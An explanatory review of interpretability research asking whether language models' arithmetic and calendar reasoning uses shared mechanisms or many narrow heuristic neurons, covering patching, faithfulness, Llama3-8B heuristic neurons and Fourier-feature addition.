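# Shared mechanisms or many narrow heuristics: what lies behind the broad competence of language models

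## Two accounts of what lies behind broad competence, and how they are tested

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. The same network can add two numbers, fix a faulty program and judge whether a letter will hurt its reader's feelings, though nobody wrote separate code for any of these tasks. Researchers have two broad accounts of how this is possible. The abilities may rest on general mechanisms that many tasks share, or on a huge collection of narrow rules that each handle a limited set of cases and together cover most of what people ask.

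Deciding between the two accounts requires examining the inside of the network, because a correct sum looks the same whichever way the network reached it. Asking the model how it reached the answer does not help either. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59. One pathway produced a rough size for the sum, another produced its last digit, and the two together gave 95. When the researchers asked for its method, the model described the schoolbook one of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Models learn to write explanations by imitating those in their training text, which is a separate process from the one that taught the network to add. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) makes the more general point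 that external behaviour cannot establish what kind of organisation has formed inside a network.

### The parts of a transformer

The models are transformers, networks that first cut text into tokens (words, fragments of words, numbers, punctuation marks). The network keeps a running state at each token's position, a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer takes this state as input and adds to it. After the last layer, the network turns the state at the final position into a score for every possible next token.

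Attention heads and MLP blocks do the adding. An attention head carries information from one position to another. An MLP block (the letters stand for "multi-layer perceptron") works on one position at a time and contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the residual stream and writes a fixed vector back into it, so the output of the block is

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

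where aᵢ is how strongly neuron i fires on this input and vᵢ is the vector it always writes. A neuron can therefore act as a small if-then rule. In Llama3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found one that fires on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Researchers also work at a coarser grain, with components, meaning whole attention heads or whole MLP blocks.

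Many neurons are much harder to interpret than that one. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats single neurons as poor units of analysis. The usual explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so one neuron responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the model's activations that represent a recognisable property of the input or the coming output. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that activates on descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When Anthropic's researchers forced it to ten times its normal maximum, the model produced first-person claims to be the bridge. The experiment matters because it showed that the feature affects the output, which its correlation with the topic could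 not establish.

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that accounts for most of the network's behaviour on a task. Finding one requires the same general kind of intervention.

### Patching, ablation and faithfulness on a made-up circuit

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the method with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". Only two components of the model contribute to this completion. An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer fires on the combination and raises the score of "Prize".

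Activation patching means replacing an internal activation with the one from another input. The researcher runs the model on "Nobel Peace" and on two unrelated words, say "green table", and saves the activations from both runs. If the researcher then reruns "Nobel Peace" but overwrites the head's output with its value from "green table", the model no longer predicts "Prize". Overwriting the neuron's activation has the same effect, so both are necessary. In the opposite direction, putting the neuron's "Nobel Peace" activation into the "green table" run makes the model predict "Prize", but putting in the head's output does not, because the neuron still receives "table" instead of "Peace". A researcher who patched only in this second direction would miss the head.

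Ablation is less precise than patching. It sets a part to zero, or to its average value over many inputs, to see what the model can no longer do. But a part may matter for several reasons, and ablation doesn't separate them. If ablating it spoils the completion of "The Colosseum is in", the part may have been handling the landmark, the English grammar or the fact that the sentence asks for a place. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) also notes that zeros and averages can push a network into states no real input would produce.

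Patching has limits too. Some networks contain backup heads that take over when a researcher disables the usual one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so an important head looked minor. A patching result also covers only the kind of prompt that the researcher tried, which matters for any claim to have found a general mechanism.

Once researchers have a candidate circuit, they measure its faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that the circuit preserves on its own:

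faithfulness = (circuit alone − everything ablated) / (whole model − everything ablated)

Suppose the intact model gives "Prize" a score of 1.0, and a model with every part set to its average gives it 0.2. With only the head and the neuron left working, the score is 0.92. Faithfulness is then (0.92 − 0.2) / (1.0 − 0.2), or 0.9. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of how models close brackets, accepts a circuit at that level. Nikankin and colleagues report 0.96 for arithmetic in Llama3-8B.

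A high faithfulness score means little unless the circuit is small because, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes, the entire network is trivially faithful to itself. The score also depends on what replaces the activations outside the circuit. Nikankin and colleagues used average activations, whereas *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026), which studied models that process both sound and text, used activations from a contrasting input, so a score of 0.9 under one method may not be comparable to 0.9 under the other. More important here, faithfulness shows which parts of the network do the computation but not how they do it, so a circuit that scores 0.96 may contain a single algorithm or several hundred heuristics.

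### From lookup table to algorithm

A lookup table, which only stores answers, is at one end of the scale. The philosopher Ned Block imagined such a machine, now known as Blockhead, that would pass for intelligent by retrieving replies from an enormous list. A general algorithm, one procedure that handles every case of a task, is at the other end. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) cites a small network that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. Researchers reconstructed the network's algorithm completely from its weights and activations.

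Heuristics lie between memorization and robust algorithms. A heuristic is a simple rule that responds to a limited pattern in the input and pushes the output towards answers that usually fit that pattern. A bag of heuristics is a large number of such rules whose small contributions add up to an answer, with no single procedure covering all cases. Nikankin and colleagues describe language models as doing arithmetic this way, using "neither robust algorithms nor memorization".

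A pure lookup table, an algorithm and a bag of heuristics would behave differently on inputs the model has never seen. The lookup table has no answer for them. The algorithm should do as well on new inputs as on old ones until it runs out of some resource, such as room for more digits. The bag of heuristics should succeed on new inputs where its rules agree and fail in a patterned way where they conflict.

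Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, tested this with questions such as which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m. The correct method is to convert both to one unit. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the first length's numeral is larger by 1.96 and the second's unit is larger by 2, so 1.2 m is ahead by 0.04. Models from the Qwen and Olmo families did well when the true difference was large but badly on near-ties like this one. For near-ties between metric lengths, knowing only which numeral was larger and which unit was larger explained 76% of the variation in the preferences of one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, while the true difference explained 2%. Part of that gap arises because the true difference hardly varies among near-ties, so it cannot explain much. Over all comparisons, the figures were 82% and 69%. Changing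 the model's internal representation of the two cues also shifted its answers as the heuristics account predicts.

A single model can use both shared mechanisms and narrow heuristics. Beckmann and Queloz argue that stored fragments, heuristics and compact circuits coexist in the same network, and that researchers should ask which of them handles a given task. More than one can contribute even to a single answer. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, it uses both an intermediate step through Texas and a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. They confirmed the intermediate step by swapping in the features for California, which changed the answer to Sacramento.

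Cases in the middle of the scale are hard to classify because any computation can be broken into simple rules, given enough of them. Even long addition is a set of small lookups and carries. The term "bag of heuristics" therefore has to mean a set of simple rules that no short procedure organises, and the evidence for that is mostly in the pattern of errors.

### Two questions that are easy to run together

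So far the issue has been unity within a task, which is the degree to which one procedure handles all cases of that task. Sharing across tasks is the degree to which different tasks depend on the same parts doing the same job. A shared mechanism is a set of internal parts that does the same computation, with the same causal effect, in several tasks. The degree of unity within a task does not determine the degree of sharing across tasks, or vice versa.

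A clean algorithm may serve one task or several, but the modular-addition network had only one to learn. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) worked out the algorithm of a small network that added six-digit numbers, copied its weights into a larger network, and trained that one mostly on subtraction. The larger network used the addition circuit for both operations. Because the researchers inserted the circuit themselves, the result shows that training will use a general procedure already in place, but not whether training would build and share one on its own.

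| | Serves one task | Serves several tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **One procedure** | A small network's algorithm for modular addition | An addition circuit that a larger network also uses to subtract |
| **Many rules** | Neurons in Llama3-8B that matter for subtraction and for no other operation | A lookup feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that serves both sums and journal citations |

Some rules of thumb are also shared between tasks, while others are specific to one. Nikankin and colleagues found that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each arithmetic operation were unique to it, and the rest were also used for at least one other. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the sharing goes well beyond arithmetic. To compute 36 + 59, the model uses a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. Lindsey and colleagues found the same feature active in a table of astronomical observations, where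 a measurement that began at minute 6 and should last about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. It was also active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the volume number and the journal's founding date give the year 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9, the predicted year became 1998, which shows that the feature had the same function there as in a plain sum. The feature is therefore a shared mechanism as well as one entry in a memorised table.

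It is therefore a mistake, and one that much of the public argument has made, to treat shared parts as evidence that a model has a general algorithm, or heuristics as evidence that its tasks run on separate machinery.

### Who expects what

Some prominent researchers expect to find compact internal models of the world in language models. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds that a network that predicts text well must learn a "compressed, abstract, usable representation" of the people and events behind the text (quoted in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* by Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute). The speaker in CBMM's *Language Models as World Models*, a talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that it is hard to believe models merely manipulate strings once they can tell long stories about counterfactual situations. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark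 went further and reported "literal world models" of space and time. In *muddles about models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted their data but rejected their conclusion, because activations that correlate with places and dates need not form a causal model of either.

Mitchell, by contrast, argues in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (February 2025) that claims of abstract world models in language models lack strong support. She suggests that very large bags of heuristics may explain the models' abilities, as they seem to in a network that learned the board game Othello. She thinks people probably use both abstract models and heuristics, and guesses that our limited memory, speed and energy force us to abstract. Her paper with the Krakauers describes the contrast as doing "more with less" versus doing "more with more". Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount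 a Comeback* (September 2025) goes a little further, describing present systems as having learned disconnected rules of thumb, some of which contradict each other.

Others accept that models rely on heuristics but deny that this limits them much. *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, a 2024 post by the pseudonymous writer Sodium, proposes that networks generalise by combining learned rules in ways the training data never contained, and that enough rules and combinations would suffice for general intelligence. On this view, planning or a world model may be real and still be made of heuristics. Sodium concedes that some versions of the idea are unfalsifiable, but also points out that simple rules are easier for researchers to find than complex structures, so anyone who counts heuristics in published work will probably overestimate their share. The worry is fair, given that Lindsey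 and colleagues say their tools gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The difference affects how an auditor can look for a model's goals. If many behaviours use one mechanism that holds a goal, an auditor can hope to locate it once and then test it widely, but a tendency made up of thousands of situational rules may have no such single location. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubts in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* that future systems will divide into an objective function and a world model, though many arguments about the dangers of AI assume they will.

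## Rules of thumb in single neurons: how Llama answers 226 − 68

Much of the current debate stems from work by Nikankin and colleagues, who traced how four language models do arithmetic down to single neurons. Arithmetic is a good test case because stored answers should look quite different inside the network from a procedure like column subtraction.

The four models were Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, and two older open models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Each prompt contained only a whole number from 0 to 300, an operator, a second number and an equals sign, as in "226 − 68 =". The researchers left out instructions and worked examples because these might have activated parts of the network unrelated to arithmetic. Each model represents every number up to some limit (1,000 in the Llama models) as a single token, and the researchers used only problems whose answers fell below that limit. The model therefore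 had to produce 158 in one step rather than digit by digit.

They also kept only the problems that a model answered correctly, which left far more problems to study in some models than in others. Llama3-8B solved 97% of additions, 96% of subtractions and 84% of multiplications, while Pythia-6.9B solved 30% of additions and only 4% of subtractions. The bare prompts may partly explain Pythia's low scores, since *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports 77% accuracy for Pythia with instructions in the prompt and numbers below 100. Even so, the evidence is much stronger for the Llama models, and the results below are for Llama3-8B unless otherwise stated.

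### From the whole network to 3,200 neurons

The researchers began with activation patching. They ran the model on 226 − 68 and overwrote one component's activation with its value from another problem, say 21 + 17, whose answer is 38. They then measured how far the output moved from 158 towards 38:

effect = ½ × [ (P\*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P\*(158)) / P\*(158) ]

P is a probability before the swap, and P\* is the same probability after it. Suppose the swap raises the probability of 38 from 0.01 to 0.04 and lowers the probability of 158 from 0.9 to 0.6. The effect is then ½ × (3 + 0.5), or 1.75.

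In the resulting circuit, the first MLP block adds information about each number at that number's own position. One of its neurons, for example, fires on numbers that end in 8. Three attention heads copy the first number, the operator and the second number to the position of the equals sign, where the MLP blocks of the middle and late layers produce the answer. Addition, subtraction and division each need only six attention heads, while multiplication needs 20.

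The researchers trained linear probes to find out where the answer first appears. Each probe is a simple classifier that uses the residual stream at one layer and position to pick one of 1,000 possible answers. The probes succeeded only at the last position, from layer 16 of the model's 32 onward. Probes can detect information that the model never uses, but patching had already shown that the MLP blocks at this position affect the output.

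Patching individual neurons in those blocks then showed that very few of them matter. Faithfulness stayed high when the researchers kept only about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, and set the others to their average values. Over 16 layers, this comes to 3,200 neurons for each operator.

### A neuron's key and its value

To interpret these neurons, Nikankin and colleagues used an idea from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020). The fixed vector vᵢ that neuron i writes is its value. The neuron also has a key, kᵢ, which determines how strongly it fires:

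aᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

Here x is the residual stream at that position and f is a function that damps weak matches. (In the Llama models aᵢ is a product of two such matches, but the idea is the same.) The value vᵢ can be translated into tokens by comparing it with the vector uₜ that the model uses to score token t. Ignoring later layers, neuron i adds about aᵢ(vᵢ · uₜ) to that token's score.

Neuron 1647 in layer 29 fires on subtractions whose result is divisible by 8. The tokens its value vector promotes most are 192, 384, 288, 576 and 336, all multiples of 8. Nikankin and colleagues call this a direct heuristic, because the neuron itself promotes plausible answers. Neuron 360 in layer 16 fires when the second number ends in 8, but its top tokens, such as 369, 271 and 761, have no obvious connection with the answer. It is an indirect heuristic, and its output probably matters as an input to later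 layers.

The researchers examined many such patterns and identified five types of rule, most of which can apply to either operand or to the result.

| Type | When the neuron fires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A number lies in a certain interval | The result is between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | A number leaves a certain remainder | The result is divisible by 8 |
| Digit pattern | Certain digits have certain values | The second number ends in 8 |
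| Identical operands | The two numbers are equal | In subtraction, the neuron promotes 0 |
| Several results (division only) | The result belongs to a small, unrelated set | The result is 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

### Adding up the rules for 226 − 68

Several indirect rules apply to this problem, including "the first number is even" and "the second number ends in 8". Different direct rules can then promote 158 because it lies between 150 and 180, ends in 8, has 5 as its tens digit, or leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3. The identical-operands neuron should not activate.

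The scores in the following table are invented for illustration, but the rules are of the types that the researchers found.

| Rule about the result | 158 | 157 | 168 | 258 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 | 0 |
| Ends in 8 | +0.8 | 0 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Tens digit is 5 | +0.6 | +0.6 | 0 | +0.6 |
| Remainder 2 after division by 3 | +0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **2.8** | **1.6** | **1.8** | **1.4** |

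Each of these rules also fits many wrong answers, but only 158 fits them all. If these were the only four candidates, the totals would give 158 a probability of about 52%. With five neurons per rule instead of one, every total would be five times as large and the probability would rise to about 99%. Many small contributions can therefore produce a confident answer if they agree.

A neuron can fire on results that end in 8 only if its input already distinguishes those problems from others. The table doesn't show how the network makes that distinction, which may be the hardest part. This is easy to imagine for a range rule, because a neuron could respond to a band of differences if the residual stream carried the rough size of both numbers. It is harder to see how the network gets a last digit of 8 from a 6 and an 8. The indirect heuristics presumably help, but Nikankin and colleagues do not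 reconstruct the steps that lead from them to the direct heuristics. The label "result ends in 8" therefore describes what a neuron responds to without explaining how the network computed that digit.

### Knocking out the rules

To decide whether a neuron implements a rule that covers k problems, the researchers listed the k problems on which the neuron was most active. For direct heuristics, they instead listed the k problems whose correct answers the neuron promoted most. If at least 60% of the listed problems were ones the rule covers, they counted the neuron as implementing the rule, and one neuron could implement several. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operator implemented at least one rule. The rest had patterns that nobody could clearly identify.

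A matching pattern doesn't prove that a neuron affects the answer, so the researchers set all the neurons of one heuristic to zero and tested the model on 100 problems to which the rule applied and 100 to which it did not. The model had solved 95% of these problems on average before the change. Accuracy fell by 29 points on average on the problems the rule covered, and usually by less on the others. The illustrative table shows why it didn't fall further. Without the "ends in 8" rule, 158 still scores highest, but its lead over the next answer shrinks from 1.0 to 0.4. Some neurons also fail to fire on problems that their rule covers, so removing them makes no difference there.

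In a second experiment, the researchers identified which heuristics should apply to each problem and knocked out the neurons that best matched them. This did far more harm than knocking out the same number of neurons from heuristics that did not apply. The same held for the other three models, with the clearest effects in the Llama models. This is the best evidence in the study because it shows that the labels predict which neurons a particular answer depends on.

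The researchers also compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The failures had slightly more heuristic neurons on average, so they do not seem to result from too few applicable rules. But the neurons' combined contribution to the correct answer was lower in the failures. This difference was small, and it does not show whether the model's wrong answers are the ones that conflicting rules would produce.

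To see how the heuristics developed during training, Nikankin and colleagues studied Pythia-6.9B, whose developers had published copies of the model from many points in its training. They examined copies from step 23,000, the earliest that did arithmetic reasonably well, to the final step, 143,000, and found that the final set of heuristic neurons built up gradually. At the intermediate stages, neurons that were also in the final set accounted for 79% of the heuristics' contribution on average. Knocking out 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage, so there was no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier mechanism. Nor was there any sign of grokking, the abrupt switch from memorised answers to a general method that some small networks show. But these checks don't cover the first 23,000 steps, and the model solved few of the additions and hardly any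 of the subtractions.

### Could simple neurons add up to an algorithm?

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use no single coherent algorithm. Their experiments support the claim that many neurons with simple patterns jointly produce the answer, but it is less certain that this rules out such an algorithm.

Part of the problem is the classification. People chose the types of rule by looking at neurons, which the researchers acknowledge may impose human categories on the model. There are also many rules a neuron could match, and it needs to match only one. Remainder rules alone come in 83 versions for each operand and for the result. The 60% threshold is hard to meet for a narrow rule such as "the result is between 150 and 180", which covers about 9% of the possible subtractions. It is much easier to meet for "the first number is even", which covers about half of all problems,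 so a neuron unrelated to evenness would already overlap with it by about 50%. The knockout experiments partly address this worry, since arbitrary labels would not have predicted which problems the model did worse on.

They do not answer a deeper objection, which is that a genuine algorithm could look just like this when seen one neuron at a time. For example, 158 leaves remainders of 3, 4 and 4 when divided by 5, 7 and 11, and it is the only number below 385 that does. A network could therefore solve any problem whose answer is in that range by computing the answer's three remainders and choosing the number that fits them all, a general procedure based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Yet the matching method would label each of its neurons a remainder heuristic, and knocking out the neurons relevant to a problem would ruin the answer, as it did in Llama.

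*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes something similar in small networks trained only on modular addition. Each neuron fires on a group of numbers that share, or nearly share, a remainder, and the overlap of the groups identifies the answer. Earlier researchers had taken differences between neurons in such networks as signs of different algorithms, but McCracken and colleagues found one abstract algorithm behind them all. The result shows that simple neurons can together carry out an algorithm, but not that Llama works this way, because these networks learned only a single artificial task.

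*Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) also provides evidence of organisation in Llama itself, identifying separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds of an answer. When the researchers ran Llama3-8B on 347 + 231 = 578 but replaced the units group's activations with those from 261 + 512 = 773, the model answered 573, changing only the last digit. Such swaps produced exactly the intended answer in 51% of additions for the units group, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The researchers suggest that many heuristics are fragments of these groups. For example, a neuron for results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds group, and one for even results belonged to the units group.

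That would make the bag of heuristics much tidier than its name implies, but the comparison was small and exploratory. The digit groups are also far less selective than Nikankin's 200 neurons per layer, since together they include about 60% of the MLP neurons in a layer. Baeumel and colleagues also built their main experiments from problems without carrying. When they swapped in a units sum that should have carried a 1, the model mostly changed the last digit and left the tens digit unchanged, so another part of the network probably handles carrying. The subtraction 226 − 68 requires borrowing twice, so separate digit groups cannot solve it by themselves.

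Other researchers have interpreted neurons of this kind as parts of one procedure. Kantamneni and Tegmark did so for GPT-J, one of the four models in the original study, and Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B with simple periodic patterns whose outputs combine into a sum. The best evidence for a bag of heuristics is that neurons miss cases that their rule covers, and that Llama3-8B gets about one multiplication in six wrong even though the numbers are small. An exact algorithm would not make these errors, but a noisy version of one might, so a bag of heuristics is a plausible description of Llama's arithmetic but not the only one.

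The neurons are less specialised than the phrase "narrow rules" suggests, and perhaps less than the researchers' own figure of 45% unique neurons per operator implies. Their appendix gives an average Jaccard overlap of 54% between two operators, which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. Two sets of 3,200 would therefore share about 2,240 neurons, or 70% of each. The estimate depends heavily on how researchers choose the neurons. Baeumel and colleagues ranked them by how well they distinguish digit sums, and found an overlap of only 9% to 20% between addition and subtraction. Changing the wording of a problem seems to matter less than changing the operator. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) used the original method and the same 60% threshold in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, and found a common core of heuristic neurons active in plain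 sums, word problems and Python code.

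## An addition mechanism used for numbers, months and clock times

Several language models represent a number roughly by its remainders. Their activations contain a few circles, with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 100. A number's position on a circle depends only on its remainder after division by the period, so 8, 18 and 28 share one position on the circle of period 10. These representations, called Fourier features, turn addition into rotation, much as the hour hand of a clock turns from 6 to 2 in eight hours.

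### 6 + 8 on four circles

On a circle of period T, the number n has the angle 360° × n/T. To add two numbers, the network adds their angles on every circle.

| Period | Angle of 6 | Angle of 8 | Sum of the angles | Position of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0 |
| 5 | 72° | 216° | 288° | 4 |
| 10 | 216° | 288° | 504°, or 144° | 4 |
| 100 | 21.6° | 28.8° | 50.4° | 14 |

An even number that leaves remainder 4 after division by 5 must end in 4, which the circle of period 10 also shows. The circle of period 100 then separates 14 from 4, 24 and the other numbers that end in 4. This circle could in principle identify any number below 100 alone, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, so a little noise would turn 14 into 13 or 15. On the circle of period 2, neighbours are on opposite sides. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an article from Goodfire,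 a company that studies the insides of neural networks, suggests that this is why models have circles with short periods as well as long ones.

The network represents each position by two coordinates, a cosine and a sine. With w = 2π/T, the coordinates of the sum are

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The number 6 has the coordinates (−0.81, −0.59) on the circle of period 10, and 8 has (0.31, −0.95). The first formula gives −0.25 − 0.56 = −0.81 and the second gives −0.18 + 0.77 = 0.59, which are the coordinates of 4.

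To get back to an ordinary number, the network can score every candidate c by how well its positions match those of the sum:

score(c) = Σ cos(2π(a + b − c)/T), added up over all the periods T

If the four circles count equally, 14 scores 4.0, while 13 and 15 score only 1.1. The next highest scores are 3.8, for 4 and 24, which differ from 14 only on the largest circle. A network that adds this way should therefore make many errors of exactly 10.

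### From a one-layer network to GPT-J

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found this procedure in a single-layer transformer trained only to add modulo 113. Trained on 30% of the possible pairs of numbers, the network learned to answer almost all the others correctly. It used five circles, on which successive numbers were 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 steps apart, each step being 1/113 of a full turn. Removing the five frequencies that correspond to these circles reduced the network to guessing, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance. When the researchers replaced the network's output scores with a weighted sum of five cosines, the error on new problems fell, which is unusually strong evidence that the formula describes what the network computes.

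A language model learns from ordinary text, in which sums are a tiny part, so there was no guarantee that it would find the same method. Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for it in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using sums of numbers below 100. They described each number by circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100 plus a straight line for its size, a combination they call a helix:

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), …, cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

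Here C is a matrix, fitted to the model, that maps the nine values in the brackets into the residual stream. To test the description, the researchers took a sum with the wrong first number and patched in the right one. Patching in GPT-J's full activation raised the score of the correct answer by 8.3 at the best layer. The fitted helix alone raised it by 7.2, so most of the effect on GPT-J's answer comes from what the helix describes. The nine directions in which the activations varied most raised it by 6.1.

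In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices of both numbers to the final position, mostly in layers 9 to 14. The MLP blocks of layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later blocks turn it into scores for the possible answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that 46% of the wrong numbers GPT-J gave were 10 too low and 28% were 10 too high. Adding by rotation would explain these errors, but so would any other method that works out the last digit separately.

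The evidence was weakest for the middle step. The researchers showed that certain blocks received two helices and produced a third, but they could not find the multiplication of cosines and sines that should turn the first two into the third. Their results were also weaker for Llama-3.1-8B, which they suspect combines several methods of addition.

### How Llama gets from August to February

Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B works out the month six months after August by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and only then turning 14 into February. The months also form their own circle in the model's activations, but the model does not get the answer by moving half-way round it.

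The researchers asked the model to add intervals to months, weekdays and times on a 24-hour clock. When the interval was no longer than one full cycle, it answered 82% of the month questions, 92% of the weekday questions and 97% of the clock questions correctly. With intervals of up to two cycles, accuracy fell to 65%, 71% and 71%. The model had trouble passing the end of the cycle. For months, it was always right when the sum was 12 or less, but right only 55% of the time when the sum was more. These mistakes suggest that the model doesn't simply move around a circle, because the step from December to January should then be as easy as any other.

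To find where the model combines the two inputs, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search. Patching the whole residual stream at a position would move the starting month, the interval and much else together, so this method looks for a small set of directions that contain only one of them. It works as follows:

1. The researchers write down the steps they think the model follows, such as "convert the month to a number, add the interval, convert back".
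2. They choose two prompts, say "two months after April" and "six months after October". If they could transfer only the starting month from the second prompt to the first, the model should answer the question "two months after October" with December.
3. They leave the model unchanged and train a matrix R, whose columns are the directions, so that swapping only what lies along those directions produces December. The new state is h + R(Rᵀh′ − Rᵀh), where h comes from the first prompt and h′ from the second.
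4. They test the directions on pairs of prompts that played no part in training R.

Eight directions in the 4,096-dimensional residual stream were enough for months. Just before the MLP block in layer 18, swapping the starting month gave the expected answer in 93% of tests, and swapping the interval gave it in 97.5%. Just after the block, swapping the starting month worked far less often, but the researchers could now swap the resulting month with 85% success, so the block had evidently combined the inputs. The same happened in this block for weekdays, clock times and plain sums, although the two numbers in a plain sum were harder to separate beforehand.

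Success within one task is weaker evidence than it looks, because the search trains R to produce the predicted answers. Moving activations between tasks is a better test, since the researchers trained the directions for each task separately. They patched activations from "6 + 8 =" into a months question, using the combined directions of both tasks. If the model represents the month at this point as an ordinary sum, the later layers should convert 14 into February, even though the 14 came from a question about numbers. This worked in at least 40% of cases for each of the three kinds of question. For months, it worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly without patching.

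The researchers also patched in the opposite direction, moving activations from "six months after August" into a plain addition prompt. The model then tended to answer 14, the sum of 8 (for August) and 6. Over 60% of these patches produced the predicted sum or that sum plus 100, and none made a month more likely. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but they produced different numbers after patching, so at this stage the model had not yet reduced the sum to a place in the year. The occasional answer of 114 would be consistent with the model representing the sum on circles, because 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle whose period divides 100.

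The researchers repeated the test with month questions that the model had answered wrongly, such as "twenty months after October". The correct sum appeared in 63% of these interventions. So for many of its wrong answers, the model had added correctly but failed to convert a sum like 30 into a month, although an evaluator who saw only the wrong month would have blamed the addition.

The results for weekdays are less consistent: patching between weekdays and sums works best if Monday counts as 5, but another experiment worked best with Saturday as 0. Feucht and colleagues do not claim to know how the model numbers the days. They also do not explain how the model converts 14 to February, and they did not study questions that count backwards.

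### The 28 neurons in layer 18

Feucht and colleagues then trained probes on plain sums and found circles in the residual stream with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Using the same probes, they also found circles in the calendar tasks. They saw no sign that the model used a circle of period 12 to add months. A circle representing the resulting month appeared at the final position only in layers 22 to 25.

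The researchers could also steer the model by rotating these circles. If they set the sum for "four months after March" to 6 instead of 7, the model should answer June. On average this worked for all the tasks, but only when they made the circles ten times their natural size, and it barely affected some questions. The steering experiment shows that the circles can control the answer, but it is weak evidence that they do so at their natural size. The patches between tasks are better evidence because they used activations that the model itself had produced.

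The researchers searched layer 18 for the neurons responsible, selecting those whose output vectors lay largely within the directions that hold the sum. They found 28 for plain addition, about 0.2% of the MLP neurons in that layer. Using the same standard, they found 16 for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for clock times, and all but one of these were among the 28. The calendar tasks thus use parts of the addition mechanism, and the neurons with the longest periods are not used where the sums are small.

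The table gives the model's accuracy before and after two changes to layer 18, for intervals of up to one cycle. The starting accuracies differ slightly from those above because they come from a separate run.

| Task | Model unchanged | 28 neurons set to zero | Only the 28 neurons kept | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sums | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
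| Clock times | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |

The 28 neurons account for nearly all of this layer's contribution to the answers. But the model still answers half the clock questions without them, so other layers must contribute to the answer or provide another way of reaching it. The loss on plain sums when only the 28 remain comes mostly from sums of two large numbers, which suggests that the set leaves out some neurons with long periods.

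The 28 neurons fall into groups by period. Each neuron fires at regular intervals as the sum increases and writes to the circle with the same period. For instance, six neurons have a period of 5. Each adds an arrow to that circle, longer when the neuron fires more strongly, and together the arrows point to the sum's remainder after division by 5. Two other neurons encode whether the sum is odd or even. Setting only those two to zero made the model give more probability to the numbers on either side of the correct answer.

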